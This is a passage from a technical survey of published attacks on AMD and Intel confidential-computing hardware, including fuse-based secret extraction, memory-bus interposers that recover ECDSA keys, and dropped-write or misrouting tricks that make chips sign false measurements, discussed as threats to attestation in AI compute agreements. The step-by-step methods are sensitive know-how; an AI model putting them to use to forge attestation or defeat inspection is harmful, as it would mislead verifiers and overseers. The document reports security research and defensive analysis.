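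MilanLaunchy exploits a mistake in how Milan handles encrypted firmware. AMD's signature covers the encrypted file but not the decrypted program. An attacker can therefore change the decryption key so that the file decrypts to something else, while the file itself is untouched and its signature remains valid. The attacker controls only the first instruction, but that is enough to send the Secure Processor to the attacker's own code. CIRCL's *CVE-2021-26315 (GCVE-0-2021-26315)* (2021) reproduces a short entry in the public vulnerability catalogue that described the flaw in November 2021. Nobody had shown publicly that it was exploitable, and Shen and Qin worked out the details by reverse engineering.

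AMD had responded in 2021 by no longer distributing encrypted firmware for Milan and by raising the bootloader's security version. It could not change the boot ROM, and Milan has no mechanism for refusing old bootloaders, so a host can restore the flawed version at any time. On its own, this doesn't let the host forge reports for newer firmware, because the old bootloader receives the seed for the lowest version and the hash chain prevents an attacker from deriving the seeds for newer versions from it. Shen and Qin agree that AMD's fix was effective as long as the root secret stayed hidden.

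BadFuse reveals the root secret. After the boot ROM reads the secret, a hardware latch blocks further reads until the machine loses power. The researchers confirmed that software trying to read it after that gets only zeros. But under factory settings, the bootloader can still write to the fuses that hold secrets, using a separate circuit that burns fuses.

A fuse can change from 0 to 1 but never back, which lets an attacker read the secret one bit at a time. The attacker burns a chosen bit to 1, restarts the machine, and looks at the key that the chip derives. If the key has changed, the bit was 0 before; otherwise it was already 1. After 256 rounds the attacker knows the whole secret. AMD had designed an error-correcting code and a checksum for these fuses, either of which could have exposed the tampering, but AMD had enabled neither.

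Shen and Qin also found a quicker way to get the root secret. Milan has an undocumented set of fuses that can hold the hash of a replacement signing key. The boot ROM trusts AMD's key until someone fills these fuses, and then it trusts the replacement. They filled the fuses with the hash of their own key, signed firmware with version 255, and received the root secret just as the 2021 team had.

Either way, they could produce valid reports for any firmware version on that chip, including versions AMD has not released. Each chip has its own secret, so an attacker must repeat the work for every chip they want to impersonate, but one chip is enough if the verifier accepts any Milan processor. The researchers loaded their firmware through the server's built-in remote management controller, and the main operating system still started normally. They have published the code.

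Both routes leave permanent changes in the chip. Reading the secret bit by bit sets every bit to 1, so the chip can no longer compute the attestation key that AMD certified for it. If an inspector started it with genuine firmware and requested a report, the report would fail verification. Installing a replacement key leaves the secret intact, but the chip should then reject firmware that carries AMD's key, unless the host has found a way to undo the change. An inspector needs the physical chip for either test, because a forged report contains no trace of the theft.

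### AMD's reply

The researchers reported MilanLaunchy to AMD on 6 January 2026 and BadFuse on 8 April. On 29 April AMD answered that its internal expert "doesn't believe any action is necessary on this ticket". AMD reasoned that BadFuse depends on MilanLaunchy, which exploits a flaw AMD had already disclosed. AMD's *MilanLaunchy Firmware Loader* (2026), published on 12 May, describes a legacy attack that AMD mitigated in 2021 and that is "not possible on modern firmware". It does not mention the fuses or the root secret.

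This answer is reasonable for owners worried about intruders on their own server, who can install current firmware, protect the flash chip from changes, and be safe from MilanLaunchy. It doesn't help a verifier who distrusts the owner, because the owner chooses which firmware the machine runs and the verifier learns of that choice only from the version numbers in the report. AMD introduced the versioned key because hosts could bring back old, flawed firmware, so the design had to withstand attacks that start this way, however old the flaw.

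AMD told customers that a virtual machine could use its attestation report to confirm that the host had installed the fix for a 2024 flaw in how AMD processors check microcode updates. On Milan, a forged report defeats that check. Shen and Qin assume only a malicious hypervisor and control over the firmware on the flash chip, so AMD could not dismiss BadFuse as a physical attack.

AMD would have had a better argument if it had said that it could do little for chips already sold. The boot ROM cannot be changed, and an owner who wants the root secret can restore the old bootloader before any new protection takes effect. The remedies that Shen and Qin propose, such as write protection for the fuses and a compulsory checksum, mostly apply to the design and manufacture of new chips. AMD could still have warned verifiers that the version numbers in a Milan report no longer prove anything if the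 machine's owner is the attacker, but its public notice gives them no reason to suspect this.

### Which generations are affected

The table shows what researchers have publicly demonstrated on each generation of EPYC processor.

| Generation | Old firmware (2019) | Voltage faults (2021) | Software alone (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naples (Zen 1) | Fixed key stolen | Fixed key stolen | Not shown; no versioned key |
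| Rome (Zen 2) | Not shown | Fixed key stolen | Not shown; no versioned key |
| Milan (Zen 3) | Not shown | Fixed key and root secret stolen | Root secret stolen |
| Genoa (Zen 4) | Not shown | Not shown | Not shown |
| Turin (Zen 5) | Not shown | Not shown | Not shown |

MilanLaunchy does not work on Genoa or Turin, because those chips also compare the decrypted firmware with a hash in its signed header. Shen and Qin ran their fuse experiments only on Milan, so it is still unknown whether the newer chips protect their fuses against writing. Anyone who found another way to run code on the Secure Processor could try writing to them.

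In August 2026 AMD disclosed another way that an attacker with physical access might be able to run code on the Secure Processor of Milan, Genoa and Turin chips. Shen had reported this too, and AMD had released fixes for the main server lines in November and December 2025. In its notice, AMD does not say that anyone extracted a key. But all the thefts in the table began with code running on the Secure Processor, so the empty rows for Genoa and Turin are only weak evidence that their secrets are safe. On Milan, AMD left the bootloader's security version unchanged when it released the fix, and signals the fix through a separate flag in the attestation report. The bootloader's seed depends on the version number, not the flag, so the update does not change it.

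A verifier can refuse reports from Milan and earlier chips. AMD uses a different root key for each generation, so an attacker cannot use a Milan secret to impersonate a Genoa chip. This policy would exclude reports forged with any of the stolen AMD attestation keys described here, but it would leave older servers unverified. It would not stop attacks that do not steal AMD's key, such as XCA's *Staleus* (2026), which uses only software to forge the data behind a report from a Genoa or Turin chip.

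## Reading the memory bus: WireTap and TEE.fail

WireTap and TEE.fail, two attacks from 2025, exploit the way Intel and AMD encrypt memory on servers. Intel had described the weakness in print four years earlier. Neither attack depends on a mistake in a processor, boot ROM or firmware, as most of the key thefts described so far did. Vendors could at least correct those mistakes in their next chips.

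A server's main memory sits on plug-in modules outside the processor. Data travels between the two along the memory bus, a set of wires on the motherboard. A TEE encrypts its data before it leaves the processor, so anyone who taps the wires sees only ciphertext. WireTap and TEE.fail recovered secrets from that ciphertext without breaking the cipher.

### Why servers have weaker memory encryption

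SGX on early PCs used stronger memory encryption. The processor kept a counter for each small block of protected memory, increased it with every write, and used it in the encryption, so writing the same value twice produced two unrelated ciphertexts. The processor also stored a check value with each block to detect whether someone had changed the block or put back an old copy. The counters were in ordinary memory, where an attacker could tamper with them, so the processor protected them with a second layer of counters, that layer with a third, and so on up to a few counters on the chip.

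*Supporting Intel® SGX on Multi-Package Platforms* (Johnson, Makaram and colleagues, 2025), which first appeared on Intel's website in March 2021, explains why Intel gave this up for servers. Customers had begun to run whole applications inside enclaves, which needed far more protected memory. Intel could store more counters on the chip, but the protected memory would grow only in proportion. Or it could add layers to the tree of counters, with each layer multiplying the protected memory by eight.

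The conference poster *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) puts the increase in memory at about 2,000-fold, from 512 megabytes to 1 terabyte. That would take four more layers in the tree, since three multiply the memory by only 512. Each layer uses memory, and the processor may have to fetch counters from several layers before it can use a block. Caching would have recovered some of the lost speed, but Intel removed the tree. *Obelix* (2025), a paper on side-channel defences, gives the same explanation for AMD's SEV, that fresh counters or random values for every write are practical for a small protected area but not for virtual machines with gigabytes of memory.

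The replacement mixes the address into the encryption:

ciphertext = Encrypt(key, address, data)

Identical data at two addresses therefore looks different on the bus. But the key stays the same while the machine runs, and nothing else in the formula changes between writes. The encryption is deterministic, so the same data at the same address always gives the same ciphertext.

Johnson and colleagues list the protections that the server version keeps and are open about its limits. It no longer detects when someone with access to the hardware alters or replays memory. It still keeps data confidential, but only if the attacker sees the ciphertext once, "and not while the system is changing the data". Someone tapping the bus of a running server sees the ciphertext change repeatedly.

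Intel did stop software from exploiting this. Server memory has spare bits for error correction, and the processor uses one to mark SGX data. An ordinary program that reads a marked location gets a fixed value instead of the ciphertext. Johnson and colleagues mention that this blocks attacks that need only the ciphertext, so Intel understood the danger. The mark doesn't stop a device wired to the bus from reading the ciphertext.

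### What repeated ciphertexts give away

Suppose a program stores a yes-or-no answer at a fixed address, nothing else in the same block changes, and an observer knows that the answer starts as "no". The first ciphertext at that address then stands for "no", and a different one means "yes". The observer can recognize either ciphertext when it appears there again, and so can read the answer without knowing the encryption key.

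To build a larger dictionary, the observer has to know or choose what the program writes. A host is well placed to do this because it controls the operating system, which decides where in memory each program's data goes. SGX makes this easier because, according to Johnson and colleagues, all enclaves on a machine share one encryption key. A host could therefore have its own enclave write known values to an address, record the ciphertexts, and later give the same memory to the enclave it wants to read.

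Asad and colleagues note that AMD went from 128-bit encryption keys on Milan to 256-bit keys on Genoa, but a longer key would not help because the observer never tries to find it. The method is limited by the number of values the data can take. A 16-byte block of random data has 2¹²⁸ possible values, and its ciphertext will almost certainly not be in anyone's dictionary, so an observer can't look up a private key as it crosses the bus. The researchers recovered the private key through a step in the signing procedure that handles only a few possible values at a time.

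### How one signature exposes the private key

Intel and AMD chips sign their reports with the Elliptic Curve Digital Signature Algorithm (ECDSA). The signer first hashes the document to get a number h, then picks a secret random number k that it will use only once. From k it computes a number r, using arithmetic on an elliptic curve. Finally it combines these with its private key d:

s = (h + r·d) / k mod n

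Here n is a large public number, and "mod n" means that only the remainder after division by n counts. Dividing by k means multiplying by its inverse, the number that gives 1 when multiplied by k. The signature consists of r and s. Anyone who has the document can compute h, which leaves k and d as the only unknowns. With two unknowns in one equation, nobody can solve for d. Someone who learns k, however, can rearrange the equation:

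d = (s·k − h) / r mod n

A toy example shows how the attacker recovers the private key. Let n = 101, h = 44, r = 52, k = 19 and s = 77. The value of r is given because computing it from k would require the elliptic curve. The attacker calculates 77 × 19 − 44 = 1,419, which leaves a remainder of 5 when divided by 101. The inverse of 52 is 68, since 52 × 68 = 3,536, which is one more than 35 × 101. Multiplying 5 by 68 gives 340, which leaves a remainder of 37 when divided by 101, so the private key d is 37. Putting 37 back into the first equation gives s = 77.

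To compute r, the signer multiplies a publicly known point on the curve by k. Because k is large, the software handles it a few bits at a time. It first fills a table with small multiples of the point, then fetches the matching entry for each group of bits in k. With four-bit groups, for example, the table has 16 entries, and a 256-bit k takes 64 fetches.

The order in which the software fetches table entries reveals k, even though the entries themselves are not secret. Chuang and colleagues compiled a dictionary of the encrypted entries, watched the bus to see which one the software fetched at each step, and recovered the bits of k, which gave them a key from a single signing operation.

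Signing code can leak k through its timing or the addresses it reads, so cryptographers write "constant-time" code, in which neither depends on k. Constant-time code doesn't protect against a dictionary, because the value it fetches still depends on k.

### WireTap: SGX on DDR4

*An Off-Chip Attack on Hardware Enclaves via the Memory Bus* (Lee, Jung and colleagues, 2020) presented Membuster, an earlier attack that tapped the memory bus of an SGX machine to read the addresses the processor requests. These addresses travel unencrypted, and an attacker can infer from their pattern what a program is doing. Chuang and colleagues, citing this paper, put the equipment cost at around $170,000. Companies that relied on TEEs often argued that physical attacks needed a laboratory and expensive equipment.

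WireTap, by a team from Georgia Tech and Purdue University, brought the cost below $1,000. The researchers used second-hand electronics to build a passive interposer for DDR4 memory, which recorded the traffic without altering it. SecurityWeek's *WireTap Attack Breaks Intel SGX Security* reports that they slowed the traffic enough to capture it and flushed the processor's cache so that the enclave's data had to cross the bus. They extracted the attestation key within 45 minutes from a machine that Intel rated as fully trusted. Intel (2025) says the affected platform is its third-generation Xeon server processors.

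These servers used Intel's newer scheme, Data Center Attestation Primitives (DCAP), instead of the group signatures that had made earlier SGX thefts so damaging. In DCAP, each processor has its own certificate, which normally accompanies the quote and contains an identifier for the chip. As *TEE Anchor* points out, a thief can therefore use a stolen key only to impersonate the machine it came from. If an inspector counts servers by their chip identifiers, a thief can no longer use a single key to fake a thousand servers.

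A host that wanted to forge quotes for many servers would have to tap each of them. At 45 minutes per server, one interposer could tap 1,000 servers in 750 hours, about a month of continuous work, and ten could do it in just over three days. Opening the servers and fitting the boards would take additional time. These estimates assume that every extraction goes as well as the published one, but a state could probably carry out the attack even on a large cluster.

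Secret Network, which had already lost its master key to ÆPIC Leak in 2022, was also vulnerable to WireTap, as was Phala, a similar network for private computation. For both, the researchers forged quotes with their own quoting enclave and obtained keys that decrypted data across the network. Crust, a storage network, uses SGX to check that its members store the files they promised to store. The researchers showed that someone with a stolen key and a modified enclave could fake the proof of storage. Crust is the closest of the three to an AI agreement, because its members use attestation to prove their own conduct to others who may distrust them.

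The team suggested several defences, including random padding in each encrypted block, faster memory buses, and encrypting the signature inside the quote. Encrypting the signature would stop someone who learns k from calculating the private key d, because the equation for d also requires s. This would work only if the host could not request a quote addressed to itself. The team soon showed on newer memory that faster buses offer little protection.

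### TEE.fail: the same method on DDR5

TEE.fail, published in October 2025 by largely the same team, extended the method to DDR5 memory and to the confidential virtual machines that most cloud providers now offer. The interposer again cost less than $1,000. The researchers needed tweezers, a simple soldering iron and a repurposed, outdated logic analyser, which records fast digital signals. Chuang and colleagues tested fifth-generation Intel Xeon and AMD Zen 5 processors. Intel's notice lists fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon and the newer Xeon 6.

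Intel requires at least eight memory modules before a server can use SGX or TDX, and on DDR5 these form 16 channels, of which the researchers could watch only one. They worked out which addresses belonged to that channel and changed the operating system to put the data they wanted to see there. They also controlled the enclave's pace to keep it in step with their recording. This would be hard for an outsider who had only slipped a device into the server, but a host has the necessary control over the software.

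TEE.fail went one step further up Intel's chain of keys than WireTap. Intel certifies a provisioning certification key for each platform. An enclave holds this key and uses it to certify the attestation keys that the machine's quoting enclaves create. Both SGX and TDX depend on that enclave. The researchers read the provisioning certification key from the enclave's memory traffic, made attestation keys outside any enclave, and certified them with the stolen key. They could then sign any SGX or TDX quote without using a TEE.

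The machine had the status "UpToDate", Intel's label for a platform with all current security updates. That status does not cover devices on the memory bus, although a verifier would normally find it reassuring. Intel told the researchers that it cannot change the memory encryption of existing processors through a microcode update. A vulnerable machine will therefore keep the same status.

Chuang and colleagues tested their forged quotes on software that people use. BuilderNet assembles blocks of Ethereum transactions, handling millions of dollars' worth each month, and relies on TDX to prevent its operators from cheating. They showed that a malicious operator could extract its configuration secrets and trade ahead of users without detection. They also broke dstack, Phala's toolkit for running ordinary applications in TDX, and passed off an Nvidia GPU attestation report from another computer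 as their own.

To attack Secret Network, the WireTap researchers tapped the memory bus while the network's own enclave was running, extracted that enclave's private key, and used it to get the master key. They didn't use the stolen Intel key, so even if Intel moved its attestation keys somewhere safer, a host could still steal the secrets of the programs that customers run.

### What TEE.fail took from AMD

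AMD keeps its attestation key somewhere safer than Intel does, in the Secure Processor, which signs the reports itself. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* makes the same distinction in its summary of TEE.fail, saying that the researchers extracted the provisioning certification key on Intel TDX, while on AMD they reopened a side channel into the virtual machine's encrypted memory.

On earlier AMD chips, the hypervisor could read a virtual machine's ciphertext and look for repeats. AMD tried to close that channel in Zen 5 with a feature called ciphertext hiding, which blocks those reads. But the ciphertext still crosses the memory bus. By observing it there, Chuang and colleagues extracted signing keys from OpenSSL, a widely used cryptographic library, as it ran inside a confidential virtual machine, even though the library's signing code was constant-time.

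| | WireTap | TEE.fail on Intel | TEE.fail on AMD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory | DDR4 | DDR5 | DDR5 |
| Processor tested | Third-generation Xeon | Fifth-generation Xeon | Zen 5 EPYC |
| TEE | SGX | SGX and TDX | SEV-SNP |
| Key taken | Attestation key | Key that certifies attestation keys | Signing keys inside a virtual machine |
| Forged reports | Yes | Yes | Not shown |

The AMD result in TEE.fail gives no reason to doubt that a Zen 5 attestation report shows a genuine chip measured certain software at launch. But a verifier usually wants to rely on what the virtual machine sends afterwards, and that depends on keys inside the machine. With the binding described earlier, a host that has read the connection key off the bus can impersonate the virtual machine.

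Suppose the attested software on a training cluster keeps a log of training runs and signs each entry with a key it created at launch. The host could let the software start, obtain a genuine attestation report that ties the signing key to it, copy that key from the memory traffic, and sign false entries on another computer. An inspector would find nothing wrong with the report or the signatures. The log would be worthless as evidence against this host, even though AMD's design would have kept the attestation key safe.

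### How the vendors and BuilderNet replied

Intel and AMD both still held that physical attacks are out of scope. Intel cited the paper by Johnson and colleagues as proof that it had stated the limits of its memory encryption from the start. That is true, and a careful engineer or a foreign intelligence service reading the paper in 2021 could have predicted WireTap. AMD likewise pointed to its own technical paper on SEV-SNP.

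Intel also recommended an optional mode on its newer Xeons that adds an integrity check to memory, to protect against interposers that alter memory, a separate class of attack. The check would not detect a passive interposer, because a passive interposer doesn't change anything in memory.

Its other advice was that platform owners should prove which machines they control, so that a verifier can judge how well the machines are guarded. Intel has since proposed a way to do this. *A CoRIM Profile for Intel Platform Ownership Endorsements (POE)* (Bronk, Zmijewski and Beaney, 2026) describes a signed statement that a particular Intel platform belongs to a named owner. A bank could use one to confirm that its data is on a large cloud provider's server and not on a machine in somebody's garage. Under an AI agreement, the named owner would be the state or company that the inspectors suspect, so the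 statement would help the inspectors no more than the list of trusted AMD keys discussed earlier. *TEE Anchor*, which proposes a similar certificate for several vendors' chips, explicitly excludes attackers with physical access to the organisation's own machines.

Flashbots, the company behind BuilderNet, had a better answer than the chip makers, at least for its own users. It replied that the researchers had attacked a non-production copy in a laboratory. The production system admits only approved operators, who must run their machines in approved cloud environments, and it checks IP addresses as well as attestation. An operator who rents a server from a cloud provider cannot enter the data center to install an interposer. Flashbots therefore saw no need to change anything.

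This is a fair defence of BuilderNet as it operates now. It also confirms the researchers' main complaint, that many such projects adopted TEEs so that users wouldn't have to trust whoever runs the hardware. BuilderNet's users still have to trust the cloud companies. Flashbots wants to eventually admit any operator who can prove their machine is in an approved data centre, and it supports work on chips that can withstand physical attack.

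*Proof of Cloud* (2025) describes one way to show where a machine is. The TEE's report authenticates a key in a TPM on the same server, and the cloud provider certifies that the TPM is its own. A separate group, the Proof of Cloud Alliance, keeps a shared register of chip identifiers and locations. Its methods for checking an entry include having members see the machine in person and fitting it with tamper-evident radio tags. Inspectors could use these methods at a declared cluster, but there the methods would have to work even if the cluster's own staff tried to defeat them. A single visit would show only that a chip was in the right hall that day. To rule out WireTap, inspectors would also need seals or cameras that reveal whether anyone opened the server between visits, since the WireTap researchers needed only 45 minutes to extract a server's key.

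## Making a genuine chip sign a false report

A host can also get a false report without stealing a key. The chip measures a virtual machine at launch and stores the measurement in a record for that machine. When the machine requests a report, the chip copies the stored measurement into the report and signs it. If the host can change the record before then, it gets a genuine signature on a measurement it chose. Revoking the chip's certificate would not solve the problem, because the same attack works on other chips of that design. The vendor would have to revoke the certificates of honest owners' chips too.

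Under an AI agreement, the host could launch the approved training program once, save its measurement, and put that value in the record of a modified program. The modified program would control the 64 bytes that a virtual machine can add to its report. It could fill them with its own connection key, or with false hashes of the training data and the finished model. The chip would sign them, and inspectors would accept them as coming from the approved program.

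Intel and AMD both keep these records in main memory, in encrypted form. Since 2024 researchers have repeatedly found ways to overwrite them.

### BadRAM and Battering RAM

AMD's chips check memory accesses against the Reverse Map Table (RMP), which lists who owns each 4-kilobyte page and what they may do with it. This check stops the hypervisor from writing to a confidential virtual machine's memory or to the record that holds its measurement.

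BadRAM, published in December 2024, got around the RMP by giving the same location in memory two addresses. Every memory module carries a small chip that stores the module's size, and the researchers changed the stored size to make the module appear larger. The processor then accepted addresses beyond the real capacity, which led to memory that already had ordinary addresses. The RMP protected only the ordinary addresses, so the host could reach the same memory through the extra ones. ITPro's *Researchers claim an AMD security flaw could let hackers access encrypted data* reports that the equipment cost less than $10 and quotes the researchers as saying that they could fake attestation reports and insert backdoors into any protected virtual machine.

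Firmware could fix this. AMD's *Undermining Integrity Features of SEV-SNP with Memory Aliasing* lists updates for Milan and Genoa, complete by October 2024, that search for duplicate addresses when the machine starts. A flag in the attestation report shows that the search finished and found none. AMD also acknowledges in the notice that some attackers would not need physical access, because an administrator can rewrite the memory module's recorded size from software if the module doesn't lock it.

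Battering RAM got around that flag in October 2025. Much of the same team built a $50 interposer for DDR4, the older generation of server memory. It passes traffic through unchanged during start-up, then redirects chosen addresses "with just a flip of a switch" (researchers' website, quoted in The Hacker News, 2025). The flag is still accurate, because there were no duplicate addresses at start-up, but it no longer shows that the memory is safe. On AMD systems with the latest firmware, the researchers bypassed attestation completely. On Intel's SGX they went further and extracted the platform's provisioning key, so the SGX attack is also a key theft.

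In *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing*, AMD announces no mitigation for Battering RAM because the attack requires physical access. A start-up check can't detect a board that activates only after the check ends, and a lasting fix would require redesigning the memory encryption.

### DDRop

Newer servers use DDR5 memory, whose redesigned commands make the address trick impractical. In September 2026, De Meulemeester and colleagues from KU Leuven, ETH Zurich, Durham University and Google found a different method, which uses a board called DDRop to drop writes to memory.

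DDRop misuses an error check in DDR5 memory to drop chosen writes. Each command to a DDR5 module carries a parity bit, which lets the module detect a garbled command. The module then discards the command and raises an alert on a separate wire. DDRop garbles the command for a chosen write and blocks the alert, so the module discards the write and the processor carries on as if the write had succeeded.

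The old contents still decrypt correctly because the encryption is deterministic and uses no counters. The researchers compare encrypted memory to a locked notebook without page numbers or dates, so its owner can't tell that the latest entry is missing.

The $159 parts cost is based on building ten boards at a time and excludes research and assembly. The team has published the board designs and firmware. Installing a board takes minutes, and after that the attack needs only software. DDRop also runs at the memory's full speed. Earlier DDR5 interposers had to slow the bus down, which an inspector might have noticed by timing the memory.

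**From a lost write to a false measurement.** A virtual machine has its own numbering of memory addresses, and page tables translate these into physical locations. Anyone who could edit the tables could point one virtual machine at another's memory. With TDX, therefore, only Intel's TDX module may change them, and it keeps them encrypted under the virtual machine's own key. The attack then runs as follows:

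1. The host launches a confidential virtual machine of its own and leaves carefully chosen encrypted data in a page of memory.
2. It asks the TDX module to turn that page into a new page table. The module tries to clear the page by writing empty entries.
3. DDRop drops those writes. The old data survives, and the processor treats it as a set of valid translations.
4. The rogue virtual machine can now reach any physical address in the server, including the control structure in which the TDX module stores the machine's measurement.
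5. The rogue machine overwrites its own measurement with that of a legitimate program and requests a report, which the TDX module issues as usual.

De Meulemeester and colleagues describe the page-table step as fully deterministic. The last step works because the hardware encrypts the rogue machine's control structure under that machine's own key. When the machine writes the attacker's chosen measurement into it, the hardware encrypts the measurement correctly.

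The same access enabled the attack mentioned earlier, in which the researchers switched a victim's virtual machine into debug mode to copy its memory. They lacked the victim's key, so whatever they wrote to the machine's control structure decrypted to random noise. That noise has practically no chance of matching a 384-bit measurement, but the debug setting is a single bit, so each attempt has a 50% chance of turning it on. An attacker who can keep trying needs two attempts on average and has a 99.9% chance of success within ten.

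By default, TDX runs in a mode Intel calls logical integrity. A stronger optional mode, cryptographic integrity, stores a keyed check value with the data, so data written under the wrong key fails the check. The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026) reports that the team demonstrated the debug attack and read a victim's memory only in the default mode.

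The forged measurement works in both modes because the rogue machine uses its own key throughout, and a dropped write leaves the old data next to its old check value, so the two still match. Intel's advice to use the stronger mode against interposers that alter memory is therefore of limited use. That mode would help a bank keep its data from a cloud provider, but this forgery could still deceive an inspector who wants to know whether the report is true.

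The board also works against SGX and SEV-SNP, but the researchers forged reports only on TDX. On AMD, they showed that they could interfere with a protected virtual machine. The result therefore supports a narrower conclusion about AMD than about Intel, although neither protects against old data.

A host using DDRop would need a board in every server that sends false reports. With WireTap, it could extract the key from one server and then move the board to the next. Boards for 1,000 servers would cost about $159,000 in parts, which is little compared with the price of an AI cluster, but the staff who installed them would be potential witnesses.

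Firmware might block this particular use of the board, for instance by having the TDX module read each new page table back from memory before using it. The host could then look for another write to drop, perhaps one that removes an old translation. The underlying weakness is in the encryption engine, which firmware can't rebuild.

### RMPocalypse and Fabricked

The remaining attacks on AMD's measurements need no board. They exploit the RMP's being stored in main memory and protected by its own entries. Until the AMD Secure Processor has filled in those entries, something else has to block the hypervisor's access to the table.

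*RMPocalypse* (2025) showed that this temporary protection was incomplete. A hypervisor could write once to the table while the Secure Processor was setting it up, and one corrupted entry was enough to defeat the rest of SEV-SNP. The researchers confirmed the flaw on Milan, Genoa and Turin, the three generations that support SEV-SNP. They used it to forge attestation, switch on debug mode, insert code into a virtual machine, and restore old register contents. SecurityWeek reported that AMD confirmed the flaw and sent patches to server makers.

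Fabricked redirected the writes the Secure Processor made to fill in the table, without interfering with the processor itself. An EPYC processor consists of several pieces of silicon joined by AMD's Infinity Fabric, a network that carries each memory request to its destination. The BIOS sets some of the routing rules at start-up, including which addresses belong to devices such as graphics cards. It then sends the Secure Processor a request to lock the rules.

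In *FABRICKED*, Schlüter, Wech and Shinde (2026) removed that request from their server's BIOS. The Secure Processor's firmware never checked whether the rules were locked, and SEV-SNP started normally. Just before the Secure Processor set up the RMP, the hypervisor changed the rules so that the table's addresses appeared to belong to a device. The Secure Processor's writes went to the device, and the table in main memory kept whatever the hypervisor had put there. The hypervisor then restored the original rules.

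This should have failed for two reasons. First, AMD's documentation implied that requests for main memory would ignore the rules for devices. Requests from the ordinary processor cores did ignore them, but the researchers found that the Secure Processor's requests follow the device rules first. Second, the firmware checked that the RMP did not overlap any device's addresses, but it used its own internal map, which did not reflect the changed routing.

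Controlling the table let the researchers write to any virtual machine's record. The Secure Processor encrypts these records but has no separate check for changes, and it uses the same key for all of them until the server restarts. The researchers launched a legitimate virtual machine and saved the encrypted measurement from its record. They then launched an altered one, confirmed that its report showed a different measurement, and pasted the saved value into its record. The next report showed the legitimate machine's measurement. Schlüter and colleagues report a 100% success rate.

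The researchers also switched on debug mode, and each attempt had an even chance of success, as in DDRop. In 1,006 trials they needed an average of 1.97 attempts and 1.59 milliseconds, and the victim could not detect the failures. An AMD report includes the debug setting, so they changed it only after the virtual machine had attested. Requesting reports more often would not necessarily expose the change, because a virtual machine's request reaches the Secure Processor through the hypervisor, which could hold it briefly while restoring the old setting.

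The team told AMD on 3 August 2025. AMD's *SEV-SNP Routing Misconfiguration* (2026), published in April, dates the main server fixes to between 26 November and 15 December 2025. It attributes the flaw to the missing check on the lock. Schlüter and colleagues had proposed a second repair, making the Secure Processor's requests follow the rules for main memory. They could not tell whether that would require a new generation of chips, and AMD's notice does not mention it.

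### Mior

In November 2026 an ETH Zurich team that included some of the Fabricked researchers published Mior. This attack also misroutes the Secure Processor's traffic, and it works on firmware that includes the Fabricked fix. The Hacker News' *New Mior and Skyfall Attacks Let Rogue Cloud Hosts Steal Secrets* (2026) reports that the team changed the BIOS to keep the routing settings unlocked, then sent the Secure Processor's writes to a graphics card it controlled.

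The team used a graphics card because it has its own memory and can return the values written to it. They believe the Secure Processor checks the values by reading them back after writing them. Start-up therefore finished without an error, but part of the real RMP in main memory remained unset, including the entry that should have protected the table itself.

The hypervisor could then rewrite the table's protections. In one test, the team turned on debugging for a virtual machine that had forbidden it, then used the Secure Processor's debug commands to read and change its memory. All 1,000 attempts succeeded. In a second test, the team copied a harmless virtual machine's measurement into a malicious one, and the malicious machine's reports then described the harmless software. Both tests worked with ciphertext hiding switched on.

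The thousand successes show that the attack is reliable on the one server the team used, which had an EPYC 9135, a Turin chip. They are weak evidence about other models. The researchers think Milan and Genoa may also be vulnerable, but could not test them because they had no suitable server whose BIOS they could change.

An attacker needs a device such as a graphics card, and control of the hypervisor and the BIOS. The owner of an AI cluster has all of these. Some motherboards refuse a modified BIOS, which would stop an ordinary customer, but Schlüter and colleagues point out that large cloud providers often have their own boards. A state could also order boards that accept its firmware. AMD can't dismiss Mior as it dismissed the interposers, because its threat model for SEV-SNP explicitly treats the BIOS as untrusted.

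AMD lists new SEV firmware for Mior dated 12 August 2026. It planned to give server makers the accompanying platform firmware in December and to release fixes for embedded chips after that. Owners then have to wait for their server maker's BIOS update, and a host that wanted to use the attack would have no reason to install it.

ETH Zurich researchers published two related attacks in 2026. In *BREAKFAST*, Giersfeld, Schlüter and Shinde (2026) changed the addresses of internal devices, such as the one that manages power, which made the Secure Processor write values chosen by the attacker. Staleus makes the Secure Processor read outdated data. According to AMD's *ASP non-Coherent Memory Access*, a hypervisor could stop the Secure Processor from reading recent changes still held in the other cores' caches. AMD has released firmware to counter Staleus.

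Together with RMPocalypse, Fabricked and Mior, that makes five published software attacks on the Secure Processor's handling of main memory in about thirteen months. AMD has responded with firmware fixes, but researchers have kept finding new ways to reach the same records. Mior may not be the last such attack, and others may have found some of these attacks before academics did.

Intel's record looks better here, but outsiders have had less to examine. Schlüter and colleagues considered both vendors but dropped Intel because its routing checks are proprietary and undocumented. They chose AMD partly because it publishes much of its firmware's source code. Google's Project Zero, a team that searches for security flaws, reviewed the risk of a malicious BIOS on TDX and found no weakness, though it also complained about the missing specifications and code.

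### EntrySign and Skyfall

Two other attacks on AMD chips do not alter the measurement. EntrySign, which The Hacker News reported in February 2025, allowed an administrator to load malicious microcode on machines with SEV-SNP. A host could in principle use this to change how the processor carries out instructions while a virtual machine's measurement stayed true. AMD has fixed the flaw, and a report can show that the fix is present, except in the Milan case already noted. If a chip lacked the fix, a later verifier could not tell from its reports whether the chip had run altered microcode.

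A team from ETH Zurich and Google published Skyfall in the same week as Mior. Skyfall steals secrets but does not forge reports. When a hypervisor deliberately makes a virtual machine fail to start, the processor leaves part of the machine's saved state in its cache, where the hypervisor can read it through a timing flaw. The three attacks in *SKYFALL* leak data from confidential virtual machines, from decrypted microcode, and from memory reserved for the computer's firmware.

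The team recovered a disk-encryption key this way, but first changed the test machine's kernel to pause while the key was in the processor's registers. The researchers say a real attacker could instead advance the machine step by step until the key appeared. A host that took a log-signing key this way could write false logs under a true attestation report, as with TEE.fail on AMD. AMD dates its microcode fix to 12 August and planned platform firmware for November. An old report would not show whether the host had used the leak.

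### What a fix does for old reports

| Attack | Published | Reports affected | What the host needs | Can firmware fix it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadRAM | December 2024 | Milan, Genoa | Memory module with a false size | Yes, since 2024 |
| Battering RAM | October 2025 | AMD with DDR4 | $50 board | No |
| RMPocalypse | October 2025 | Milan, Genoa, Turin | Hypervisor | Yes, since 2025 |
| Fabricked | April 2026 | Turin tested; AMD also patched Milan and Genoa | Hypervisor and BIOS | Yes, since late 2025 |
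| DDRop | September 2026 | Intel TDX | $159 board, hypervisor and BIOS | Not the underlying weakness |
| Mior | November 2026 | Turin tested; Milan and Genoa possible | Hypervisor, BIOS and a device | Yes; platform firmware due December 2026 |

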